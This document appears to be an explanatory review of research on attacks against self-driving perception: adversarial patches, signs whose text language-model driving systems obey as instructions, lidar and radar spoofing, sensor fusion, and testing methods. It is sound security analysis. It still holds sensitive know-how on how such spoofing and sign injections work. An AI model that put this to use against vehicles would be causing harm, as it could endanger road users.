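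Wong and colleagues calculated that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But the rule only checks direction, so it can't correct a false stop. It also makes the car more dependent on GPS, which an attacker could spoof.

The experiment used only two locations, and the programs date from 2021 and 2022. The team also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so their colours stayed the same in sun and shade, an advantage that a printed patch on a real road would not have.

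### End-to-end driving models

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on SimLingo, an end-to-end driving model that includes a language model, on ten simulated routes. Without the attack, SimLingo completed every route. With one camera frame in ten altered in ways that are hard for people to notice, it completed an average of 17% of the route, and its off-road rate rose from zero to 40%.

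Route completion alone can be misleading. Another method in the same comparison reduced it to zero, but only because the car never started moving, which also meant it had no collisions.

These changes were digital, so an attacker would need access to the camera's data. Each altered frame also took about 6.7 seconds to compute, far too long for a moving car. Zeng and colleagues suggest altering only a few critical frames, or printing the patterns as patches, but they did not test printed versions.

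They also claim that an attacker needs to know little more than that the target contains a Transformer, a very common type of neural network. Their transfer results only weakly support this. Images designed on SimLingo caused an unsafe planned path in only 13% of cases when tested on TransFuser, a model that combines cameras and lidar. Images designed on TransFuser did so in 47% of cases on SimLingo, but a much simpler and older method did equally well.

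*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test simulated physical patches on four end-to-end planners. On one drive, the patch had a "success rate" of 100% on all four, but the collision rate rose only from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the planners and from 8.3% to 25% for a third. A random texture also had a 100% success rate on one planner without changing its collision rate. Stronger evidence of harm comes from a larger set of drives, where the share of one planner's paths that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

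Attackers can also disturb the camera hardware, for example with sound waves that blur the image or with electromagnetic interference. *AD²* simulated both attacks on a 1.1-kilometre route against TransFuser and InterFuser, two driving systems that use lidar as well as cameras. Continuous blur reduced TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.1. The score is route completion multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

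Other results were erratic. Strong interference on every frame stopped TransFuser almost immediately, but applying it to every fourth frame left TransFuser's score at 100. InterFuser scored 74 without an attack and 100 under some attacks. This suggests the scores vary a lot from run to run, so only the largest drops are convincing.

### Misleading words

Driving systems built on language models can read text in a camera image, and they may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used a computer search to find signs whose wording and appearance would change such a system's decisions. The signs worked in 81.8% of cases on DriveLM, which answers questions about a scene before choosing an action, and in at least 87% of cases on a small robotic vehicle.

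Just holding up a sign often fails to fool a driving system. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM correctly stopped despite a sign reading "Proceed". When Burbano and colleagues changed the sign's colours but kept the word, DriveLM's decision changed to driving on.

Driving software can't solve this by ignoring all text, because it has to obey some signs. In one scene from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. In another, a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT" made the model turn when its user had told it to drive ahead. A real advertisement could cause the same error without an attacker.

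Somewhat encouragingly, *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that malicious instructions typed directly into a driving model's text input barely changed its planned path, as long as the text was well formed. This doesn't contradict the results with signs, because those tests used different models and delivered the instructions by a different route.

The harm also depends on how much control the language model has. If a separate layer checks each planned path, as in Waymo's cars, a misleading sign may be more likely to cause a detour than a collision.

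### What the defences cost

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Lyu and colleagues tested this and simpler filters against their own camouflage. The table shows average precision for one model in simulation.

| Defence | Normal paint | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.191 |
| Adversarial training | Not reported | 0.615 |
| Heavy image smoothing | 0.612 | 0.283 |
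| Strong JPEG compression | 0.620 | 0.113 |
| Heavy smoothing of the overhead map | 0.482 | 0.121 |

Compression made the attack more effective, and smoothing the overhead map worsened detection of both cars. Adversarial training looks almost perfect in these results, but it helped a smaller version of the model much less. It raised that model's score from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for normal paint. The training and test images also used the same camouflage. An attacker could design a new pattern against the retrained model, which the team did not test.

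Another option is to check images before the driving software uses them. The detector in *AD²* compares images from overlapping cameras and consecutive frames, and takes only 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. With no false alarms in 1,780 samples, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.17%, or some 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. The test is therefore too small to show that a car could brake on every alarm. The detector had also been trained on the same three kinds of attack used in the test. When the researchers tried to detect attacks as unusual images, without training on examples of them, only the blur stood out clearly.

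*If you're waiting for a sign...* proposes catching misleading text by checking it against the rest of the scene. If a sign marks a drone landing site as safe but the camera shows people there, the system rejects the sign. This works only when the scene contains evidence against the text. A false detour sign on an ordinary street may not contradict anything in view.

A stored map can provide that evidence for permanent signs. If it records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even when stickers hide the sign from its camera. But a car that relied too heavily on the map would miss a new stop sign or a temporary speed limit at roadworks. Wang and colleagues found nothing in manuals or on official websites to indicate that the brands they tested combine the camera with a map for this purpose.

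Rules that overrule the network can also cause errors in normal driving, as Wong and colleagues note about the GPS rules that blocked their steering attacks. InterFuser's safety controller limited the damage from most attacks, but it also made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily. Even without an attack, InterFuser ran out of time after 74% of the route.

### Attacks on public roads

These studies contain no reports of anyone using such an attack against traffic on a public road. We don't know whether it has happened, partly because it would be hard to recognise. An attacker could remove a patch or switch off a projector within minutes, and the car's records might show only an ordinary missed sign or ghost object.

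Attackers also have easier options. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it, which works on human drivers too. The protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis using only traffic cones and didn't need to know anything about the software.

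## False lidar and radar echoes, and the limits of combining sensors

A sticker that fools a camera usually leaves the car's lidar and radar data unchanged. But both sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back, so an attacker can mislead them by sending back a false signal.

### How a false echo moves a point

A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. The echo from a car 40 metres away takes 267 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives after 67 nanoseconds and the lidar treats it as the echo, it records a point 10 metres away along the same beam. To make the lidar show a car that isn't there, an attacker has to create many such points, each at the right distance to match the car's surface.

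Hiding a real object takes less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses, and the lidar picks up some of these instead of the genuine echoes. The object's points then scatter to random distances along their beams, and its shape disappears.

The simplest way to add a ghost is to record the lidar's pulse and send it back. The copy can't arrive sooner than a real echo from the attacker's position would, so the ghost can't appear closer than the attacker. To put one closer, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire next, which is possible with first-generation lidars because they fire on a fixed schedule.

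### Randomized timing and coded pulses

Many newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random. The lidar calculates distance from the actual firing time, so its own measurements stay correct, but an attacker whose prediction is off by 10 nanoseconds misplaces the false point by 1.5 metres. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on five lidars and found typical errors of 1.5 to 110 metres. Randomized timing is much less effective against a flood of pulses, because the attacker doesn't need to predict anything.

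Other lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which means they send a pair of pulses for each measurement and vary the gap between them. The receiver ignores pairs with the wrong gap. A flood of false pulses can still get past this check by chance. If one false pair in 50 has the right gap, the probability that at least one of 100 false pairs matches is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

A longer code would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the laser's total power. With N pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power, which cuts the lidar's range to about 1/√N of what a single pulse would reach. Four pulses would halve the range. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, not to resist a determined attacker.

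### Results by sensor generation

Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars, with the attack equipment no more than 10 metres away. On the Velodyne VLP-16, the first-generation model that most earlier research had used, they placed over 6,000 false points in shapes of their choice, compared with the roughly 2,000 points that a real car just ahead produces. The VLP-16 was the only lidar they measured that let them control the shape this well.

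Flooding worked on more models. The table shows the share of points flooding removed within the affected angle, and how often a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo software at 40 km/h hit a stopped car when the attack began 18 metres away.

| Lidar | Protection | Points removed | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (first generation) | None | 78% | 10 of 10 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (first generation) | None | 72% | 10 of 10 |
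| Helios (newer) | Randomized timing | 25% | 10 of 10 |
| Hesai XT32 (newer) | Coded pulses | 2% | 0 of 10 |

The 25% figure for Helios makes it look safer than it was. This lidar has an unusually tall field of view, and in the central part, where cars and pedestrians appear, the flood removed about as many points as on the older models. Whichever lidar the car used, at most one run in ten ended in a collision when the attack began only 10 metres away, presumably because the car was already braking.

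Coded pulses protected much better against attacks that hide real objects than against attacks that create ghosts. About 100 false points per scan still got through. That limit cut the success rate of hiding attacks by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16, but keeping only 100 points of a ghost car reduced the success rate of ghost attacks by just 3%. A hundred false points can be enough for a detector to report a car that isn't there, while misplacing that many points on a real car leaves most of it intact in the scan.

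The detector's training data mattered as much as the sensor. Sato and colleagues trained one detector design on five datasets and tested it with ghost cars distorted by randomized timing. The version trained on Apollo's data detected the ghost in 10% of tests, while the version trained on nuScenes detected it in all of them. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as ten points, which made real cars harder to hide but ghosts easier to create.

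### Tests on moving vehicles

Those measurements used stationary lidars, and the collisions happened in a simulator. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran tests with a moving car on a private road. A human drove the car towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane, while the researchers attacked the car's roof-mounted lidar from the roadside. They tested one lidar with randomized timing and one with coded pulses, and used a refined version of the flood against the second.

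The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for a car travelling at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Randomized timing, no attack | Randomized timing, attack | Coded pulses, no attack | Coded pulses, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
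| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The result for randomized timing is clear, because the software almost always detected the pedestrian within 40 metres until the attack began. The result for coded pulses is harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. But the attack was very effective beyond 40 metres, and a car at 60 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop under the assumptions used for debris. At that speed, a car that first detects the pedestrian at 30 metres would brake too late.

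The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program, with a first-generation lidar. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at about 5 km/h during the attack. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. The 60 km/h results show that an attacker can hide a pedestrian from a fast-moving lidar, but the team did not test how self-driving software would react at that speed.

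Before publishing, the researchers notified companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own protections.

### Varying the strength of the pulses

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, designed a lidar chip that varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. It accepts a pair only if

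|Δt_measured − Δt_sent| ≤ τ and |r_measured − r_sent| ≤ ε

where Δt is the gap, r is the first pulse's strength divided by the second's, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. A distant or dark object weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio r stays the same. If one false pair in 50 has the right gap and one in ten of those also has the right ratio, the chance that at least one of 100 pairs matches falls from 87% to 18%.

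In an indoor test with a person 40 metres away, this protection raised the share of correct measurements under attack from none to 73%. But the chip did not yet check the pulses itself. The team scanned the scene twice under attack, at two laser strengths, and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards. They tested only the flooding attack, and they note that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require another defence.

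The prototype detected dark objects only up to 50 metres away, which would limit a car to about 43 mph. The team attributes the short range to losses in the test optics.

### False radar echoes

Most car radars send chirps, which are bursts of radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. The difference f between the two frequencies therefore gives the distance:

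d = c·f / (2S)

where c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the frequency rises. If it rises by 20 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 60 metres away is 8 megahertz behind. The radar works out speed from how the echo's phase, its position in the wave cycle, changes from one chirp to the next.

A false chirp with a different delay creates a ghost at a different distance, and altered phases give the ghost a false speed. Experiments in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) combined both to imitate a car braking hard. Radio noise can also hide a real object by drowning out its echo. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) calls this trivial if the noise imitates the radar's chirps.

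An attacker normally has to know the timing and frequency of those chirps very accurately. Graff and Humphreys (2023) explain in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* that this is difficult because the chirps are fast, the vehicles are moving and the two devices' clocks drift apart. They tested their methods only in simulation.

*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies had only added false objects, and that all but one assumed the attacker already knew the radar's settings. The system it describes estimates those settings by listening to the radar. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that this system can add, remove or move objects in what the radar detects.

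The usual defence is to make the chirps unpredictable. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of radar in general, describes two ways to do this. Changing the signal from one pulse to the next defeats copies of earlier pulses, while changing it within a pulse defeats copies of that pulse's first part.

*Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) compares radars that change frequency once per frame (a group of chirps) with radars that change it for every chirp. Suppose two radars each choose at random among ten separate frequency bands. If they choose once per frame, they interfere throughout one frame in ten. If they choose again for each of 128 chirps, interference spoils about 13 chirps in each frame, and the other 115 may be enough to detect an object. Changing with every chirp also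 gives an attacker much less time to find the new frequency and follow it.

One attack, mmSpoof, reflects the radar's own signal back with a shifted frequency, so the false echo contains any secret code the radar added. The designers' *mmspoof slides* show it working while the attacker and the target were moving relative to each other. The slides list changing the radar's settings with every chirp as one countermeasure. This could help because, in the distance formula, a fixed frequency shift adds a distance that depends on the chirp slope, S. If S keeps changing at random, so does the false echo's apparent distance.

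A radar can also check whether an echo is too strong for its distance. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a car returns a sixteenth as much power at 80 metres as at 40. But a truck can easily reflect over 100 times as much power as a pedestrian, so this check catches only crude attacks.

### Early and late fusion

False echoes in one sensor may do little harm if the software combines its data well with data from the other sensors. Khan and colleagues describe two main methods of combining sensor data in their April 2026 review of attacks on perception.

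In early fusion, the software joins raw data, or the features that a network computes from them, before it looks for objects. The software uses the known positions of the sensors to line up the lidar points P with the camera image I, and then joins the two sets of features:

F = [φ_camera(I) ; φ_lidar(T·P)]

Here T converts lidar positions into camera positions, and each φ is a network that extracts features. A final network searches F for objects. It can combine faint evidence from both sensors, such as three laser points and a blurred outline. When the sensors disagree, it follows a rule learned from its training data rather than one written by a person.

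In late fusion, a separate detector for each sensor draws boxes around objects, and the software then matches the boxes. It projects the lidar's box onto the camera image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If this ratio, called intersection over union, exceeds a threshold, the software treats both boxes as the same object. Two equally tall boxes, each 40 pixels wide and offset sideways by 10 pixels, share 30 of the 50 columns they cover, a ratio of 0.6. With an offset of 20 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.33, and the match fails if the threshold is 0.5. A slightly tilted sensor can cause such an offset, so the software may register one pedestrian as two objects, each detected by only one sensor.

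### What a second sensor adds

The designer of a late-fusion system has to decide what to do with a box from one sensor that has no match from the other. Suppose the camera misses 1% of objects and the lidar misses 2%, and their errors are independent. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the car misses only 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%, of objects. But it also reports every ghost from either sensor. The table also uses made-up ghost rates of 0.5% of scenes for the camera and 0.3% for the lidar.

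| Rule | Missed objects | Scenes with a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 0.5% |
| Lidar alone | 2% | 0.3% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Both must agree | 2.98% | 0.0015% |
| Two of three, with a radar that misses 5% and has ghosts in 1% of scenes | 0.17% | 0.01% |

Someone who can attack only one sensor can still defeat either of the two-sensor rules. If detection by either sensor is enough, a false lidar echo can stop the car. If both sensors must agree, the car misses any object hidden from the lidar. The two-of-three rule prevents both attacks, but it requires a third sensor and misses more objects than the first rule.

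These figures depend on independent errors. Suppose heavy snow, or some other shared cause, blinds both the camera and the lidar 0.5% of the time. The car then misses at least 0.5% of objects even if both sensors are perfect the rest of the time. With the error rates above, the total is

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.52%

which is 26 times the original 0.02%. Halving each sensor's own miss rate would reduce this only to about 0.5%. Adding a radar that works in snow would reduce it to 0.026%, even though the radar misses 5% of objects. A mediocre sensor that fails for different reasons can thus be worth more than a better version of one the car already has.

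A second lidar often doesn't add that kind of protection. Sato and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so a car with several of them probably covers each area with only one. Software can also make two detectors fail together. If neither was trained on data containing ladders, both may mislabel the same ladder.

Early fusion has the same problem, though less visibly, because the network may depend mostly on one sensor. The camera-radar networks tested with disturbed images depended mostly on one sensor. In DriveOSS, adding a camera had mixed effects on the detection of unknown objects.

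### How little research covers fusion

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on attacks against perception, published between 2019 and 2025 and selected from 124 candidates. They sorted the attacks into 20 methods according to the medium, the part of the software attacked and the physical principle. Of the 48 studies, 41 altered a sensor's input, and only six or seven, depending on the definition, dealt with sensor fusion. Some of those attacked only one sensor, and the review cites only four that attacked several sensors in a coordinated way.

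Only 15 studies included real-world tests. Many recommended fusion as a defence against an attack on one sensor without testing whether it would work. Khan and colleagues say the gap exists partly because a coordinated attack takes expensive equipment and expertise in several fields, and because companies don't give academics access to their fusion software.

To show that fusion can fail, the team pasted a picture of a person into the camera image of a recorded street scene and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar scan. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car.

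This is weak evidence about fusion. Khan and colleagues describe a single example and give no success rate. They also edited the data directly, which avoids the physical difficulties of a real attack, such as the filters that block infrared light in car cameras. The biggest problem is the detector, PointPillars, which they call a fusion model when describing the experiment but list elsewhere in the paper as an algorithm that processes lidar points. If they used the standard version, the image had no influence on the result, and the experiment showed only that false lidar points can fool a lidar detector. Repeating the test with the altered lidar scan and the original image would show whether the image affected the result.

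### Consistency checks and their timing

Some checks for fake objects need only one sensor. A real car stops laser beams from reaching whatever is behind it, so a detected "car" is suspicious if the lidar also records points through it. Several published defences rely on attackers being unable to inject enough points to imitate a real object, but Sato and colleagues injected 6,000 points on the VLP-16 lidar, which undermines that assumption.

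Movement can also help reveal a false object. The false shapes on that lidar shifted at random by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. At ten scans per second, the difference between two such errors makes the false object's apparent speed jump by about 5 metres per second, more than a real car's speed can change in a tenth of a second. A steadier attack would be harder to catch this way, but the car could still compare the radar's measurement of the object's speed with the lidar's.

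Checks between sensors test whether their readings agree. If the camera shows a pedestrian 60 metres away, the lidar should return points from about that distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) applies this idea to localization, where false lidar points can make a car misjudge its own position. Its defence compares the lidar's estimate of movement with readings from motion sensors, which a laser can't affect. The defence suppressed sudden position errors, but its best settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

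The checks take very different amounts of time. A lidar with coded pulses receives both pulses within a microsecond, during which a car at 65 mph moves 0.03 millimetres. The camera check in *AD²* takes 0.16 milliseconds, or 5 millimetres of travel. Waiting for three lidar scans takes 0.3 seconds, or almost 9 metres. If the car starts to brake only after that check, it has to detect the object 108 metres away instead of 99. It can avoid needing most of that extra distance by slowing gently during the check.

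Waiting for a disagreement to persist prevents many false alarms. A lidar makes 36,000 scans an hour, so if the sensors disagree by chance in 0.1% of them, checking each scan separately raises 36 alarms an hour. Three chance disagreements in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But many disagreements with ordinary causes last longer than three scans. A black car may return few laser points for several seconds, and a camera mounted higher than the lidar may see over a parked car that blocks the laser.

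A check also doesn't restore the missing data. Sato and colleagues expect flooding to be easy to recognize from its random points, and suggest that the car should at least slow down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) tries to recover the real echoes from the full waveform, the record of light received over time, which may still contain them. Ordinary lidar output contains only the points extracted from that waveform, and in a flooded scan nearly all of them are false.

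### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In an August 2025 post on X, he blamed "sensor contention" and asked which sensor should take priority when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had given examples in a June 2021 talk. One was that Tesla's older software, which used radar, sometimes braked for bridges because the radar could not reliably distinguish them from stopped vehicles.

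The calculation for two sensors partly supports this, because a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an object will brake for more ghosts. Tests with failing sensors also support it. When a lidar covered only 120 degrees, a detector that combined it with cameras did worse than a separate detector that used only cameras.

But Tesla's own record shows that removing radar doesn't eliminate false detections. Some of its data on needless braking matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Musk also claimed in the post that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor conflict. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public three months later. It has since stopped them because its cars drove into closed lanes, and its recall filings do not mention conflicting sensors.

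Tesla also cites cost. At a company event in 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said the sensors were expensive and unnecessary. Cost matters a great deal for a car sold to a private owner but less for a robotaxi, where $10,000 of additional sensors spread over 300,000 miles would add about 3 cents a mile.

Tesla also argues that its customers' cars supply far more camera data than any small fleet could collect. This is its strongest argument when unfamiliar objects cause the failures, since a network can learn to recognize a ladder from enough pictures of ladders. More training data helps much less when glare hides an object completely, and the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating happened in poor visibility.

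### Waymo's case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo argues that cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses, so one can cover for another. In August 2024 it introduced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars. Waymo reduced those numbers partly to cut costs, but it kept all three kinds of sensor.

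Combining sensors helps most clearly in darkness. In the simulated night tests, the camera-only detector almost stopped working, while the one that also used lidar lost little accuracy. In heavy snow, however, the combined detector scored close to zero, which is the clearest evidence against relying on sensors to fail independently. That test did not include radar, which snow affects much less than cameras or lidar.

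More sensors also don't help if the software misjudges what they detect. Waymo's cars slowed for a flooded road and then drove into it, and they drove between cones that both cameras and lidar can detect. These failures show that a car with three kinds of sensor can still make serious mistakes, but they aren't evidence against lidar.

A camera-only car is immune to false lidar and radar echoes, but a picture of a vehicle painted on the road may fool it. A car with lidar can detect that trick, but it may stop for a wall that appears only in false lidar echoes. Requiring the cameras and lidar to agree would prevent both mistakes, but the car might then ignore a real black car that returns too few laser points.

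## How these failures are tested for

Developers try to find failures before the public does. They start by listing hazards, then run a series of tests and monitor cars in service. The later stages are more realistic, but they cover fewer situations and put people at risk.

### Listing the hazards

A test team can stage only the situations it has thought of. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel sorted possible contributors to crashes into 15 classes. They started with the 588 records in a public database of automated-car crashes as of December 2022. A few common causes accounted for most of those records, so they added cases from the news and their own experience.

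| Part of the taxonomy | Classes |
|---|---|
| The car | Mechanics, including sensors; software; maintenance; driver |
| Natural environment | Lighting; weather; animals; pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users |
| Built environment | Signs and markings; holes; bumps and debris; surface condition; other vehicles; flying objects; suspended objects |

They checked the list against 117 California crash reports from 2023, dropping one as inconsistent and looking for the main element in each of the rest. They found a class for 114 of the 116, or 98.3%. In the other two, someone in a parked vehicle had opened a door into the car's path. The lead author alone graded how well each crash fitted, so someone else might sort some differently.

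Other vehicles were the main element in 72 of the 116 crashes, and weather, lighting and surface condition in none. These counts are weak evidence about how dangerous fog is, because cars that seldom drive in fog have few chances to crash in it.

The taxonomy doesn't estimate how likely each class is or distinguish accidents from attacks by how much control an attacker has. Saffary and colleagues leave both to future work, so a team can't use the taxonomy to decide what to test first. Crash records also omit failures that happened to cause no damage, such as the 13 times Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026.

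### Replaying recorded drives

The cheapest test runs new software on sensor data recorded on earlier drives. It can show whether the new version detects a ladder that the old one missed, using data that includes the noise, dirt and glare of a real drive. The corruption benchmarks for weather and sensor faults also run software on recorded data.

But a recording doesn't react to the software. Suppose the original car drove at a steady 20 metres per second and the new software brakes at 6 metres per second squared. After two seconds of braking, the car should be 12 metres behind its recorded position and travelling at 8 metres per second. The recorded images still come from a car travelling at 20 metres per second, so the test can't show whether braking would have prevented a crash.

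Some simulators reduce this problem by rebuilding the recorded scene. The simulator used in *Sim2Val* (2025), a method for combining simulated and real tests, can render new camera views when the car leaves its original path. The further the car strays, the more of the view the simulator has to make up.

### Do simulated failures match real ones?

In a full simulation, testers can put a pedestrian behind a parked van a thousand times without endangering anyone. But the car may pass in simulation and fail on the road, which gives false confidence, or fail only in simulation, which is a false alarm.

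*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) found both errors in one experiment. The researchers drove a small vehicle around indoor tracks with obstacles, then repeated the runs in a simulator built to match. One driving program was an end-to-end network that used a camera, and the other was a conventional program that used lidar. The researchers also tried two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In one, a real vehicle received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called "mixed reality", software inserted virtual objects into the real vehicle's sensor data.

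The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the vehicle off the track.

| Test | Real | Simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard course, camera program | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, lidar program | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera program | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar program | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

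When the researchers gave the lidar program the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs on the hard course. So its failures came from perception, and they didn't show up in the simulator because the simulated data was cleaner than the real sensor's.

Mixed-reality testing matched the real failure count every time, but each test had only three to eight runs and used a toy-sized vehicle. The method also needs a real vehicle in a real place, so a company can't run it thousands of times overnight.

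Evidence of this kind is scarce. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to narrow it. Only 61 reported measures of more than one of the following: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The review calls for experiments that run the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, and report how often a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and the reverse.

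Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said a neural network may behave differently after they convert it to run on the car's computer, which has less memory and may take longer to produce an answer.

Teams can filter out some false alarms by repeating a failed test in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) re-runs failed tests several times in simulators that weren't used to find the failures. At its strictest setting, it keeps only the tests that fail every time. This filters out failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but it doesn't correct flaws that all the simulators share. If they all render wet asphalt too clearly, the car could pass its rain tests in every simulator and still be unsafe on a real wet road.

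### Injecting faults

Testers can insert errors directly instead of waiting for a simulated sensor to fail. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the information that a simulated car's perception system passes to its planner. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. The researchers ran the simulation 8,695 times without inserted errors and 9,661 times with one of six kinds of error.

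About one in 100 normal runs ended in a collision, and the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres. The table shows how each error changed those results.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with normal | Loss of closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.85 m |
| Rotated view | 2.5 times | 1.72 m |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.2 times | 1.60 m |
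| Delayed data | 1.8 times | 1.11 m |
| Shifted position | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |

The figures depend heavily on this junction. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but rotating it to the left had no significant effect. When the error affected the third crossing vehicle instead of the first or second, the odds fell to a quarter of normal.

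The experiment measures how dangerous an error is once it occurs, but not how often it occurs. If ghost vehicles were four times as common as missed ones, they would cause more of the additional collisions, even though each ghost is less dangerous.

Other tools insert faults earlier in the processing chain. The test bench in *FaultGene* (2026) connects real computing hardware to a simulated drive. It delays sensor data, tilts sensors and flips single bits in the processors, so that errors spread through the software as they would in a car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers a free toolkit for cameras, radar and lidar, because earlier sensor-fault tools covered at most cameras and lidar. Inserting faults at this stage tests perception as well as planning, but the results apply only to the system tested.

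### A search for failing scenarios

Random faults rarely make a good system fail. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in ahead. The tests added random errors to that vehicle's perceived position. In 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the other vehicle.

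They then used adaptive stress testing, in which a second program learns to cause a collision:

1. The team specifies how likely position errors of each size are. Here the typical error along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance.
2. At each moment of the drive, the attacking program chooses an error a. The truck's planner receives the false position and responds, and the simulator moves both vehicles.
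3. The program receives log p(a) as its reward for that moment, where p(a) is the probability density of the error. Unlikely errors therefore cost it more.
4. If the run ends without a collision, the program also receives a penalty, −α − c·d, where d is the closest the vehicles came and α and c are constants. A near miss costs less than a wide one, so the program can tell when it is getting closer.
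5. The program adjusts its choices to earn more reward, and the next run begins.

After 1,000 training runs, the program caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Because the program chose the errors, this figure doesn't measure how often the car would crash in ordinary driving. The program also tended to repeat one pattern. A different method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its samples, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were far more probable under the team's assumptions and the collisions were more varied.

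In four of those nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop in time. The team classed the other five as planner failures. An engineer could start with those five, since better planning might have prevented them without changing the sensors.

The error model in step 1 determines which errors count as improbable. Warner and colleagues chose it as a safety limit and did not base it on measurements of a real sensor. It scores the error at each moment separately, so it treats a steady offset of several metres as almost impossible, even though a knocked sensor could produce one.

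A search also covers only the scene and variables that its users choose. If it can vary only a car's position, for example, it will never reveal that the truck doesn't react to a ladder. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), users generally don't base these choices directly on crash records.

### Tracks, supervised drives and cars in service

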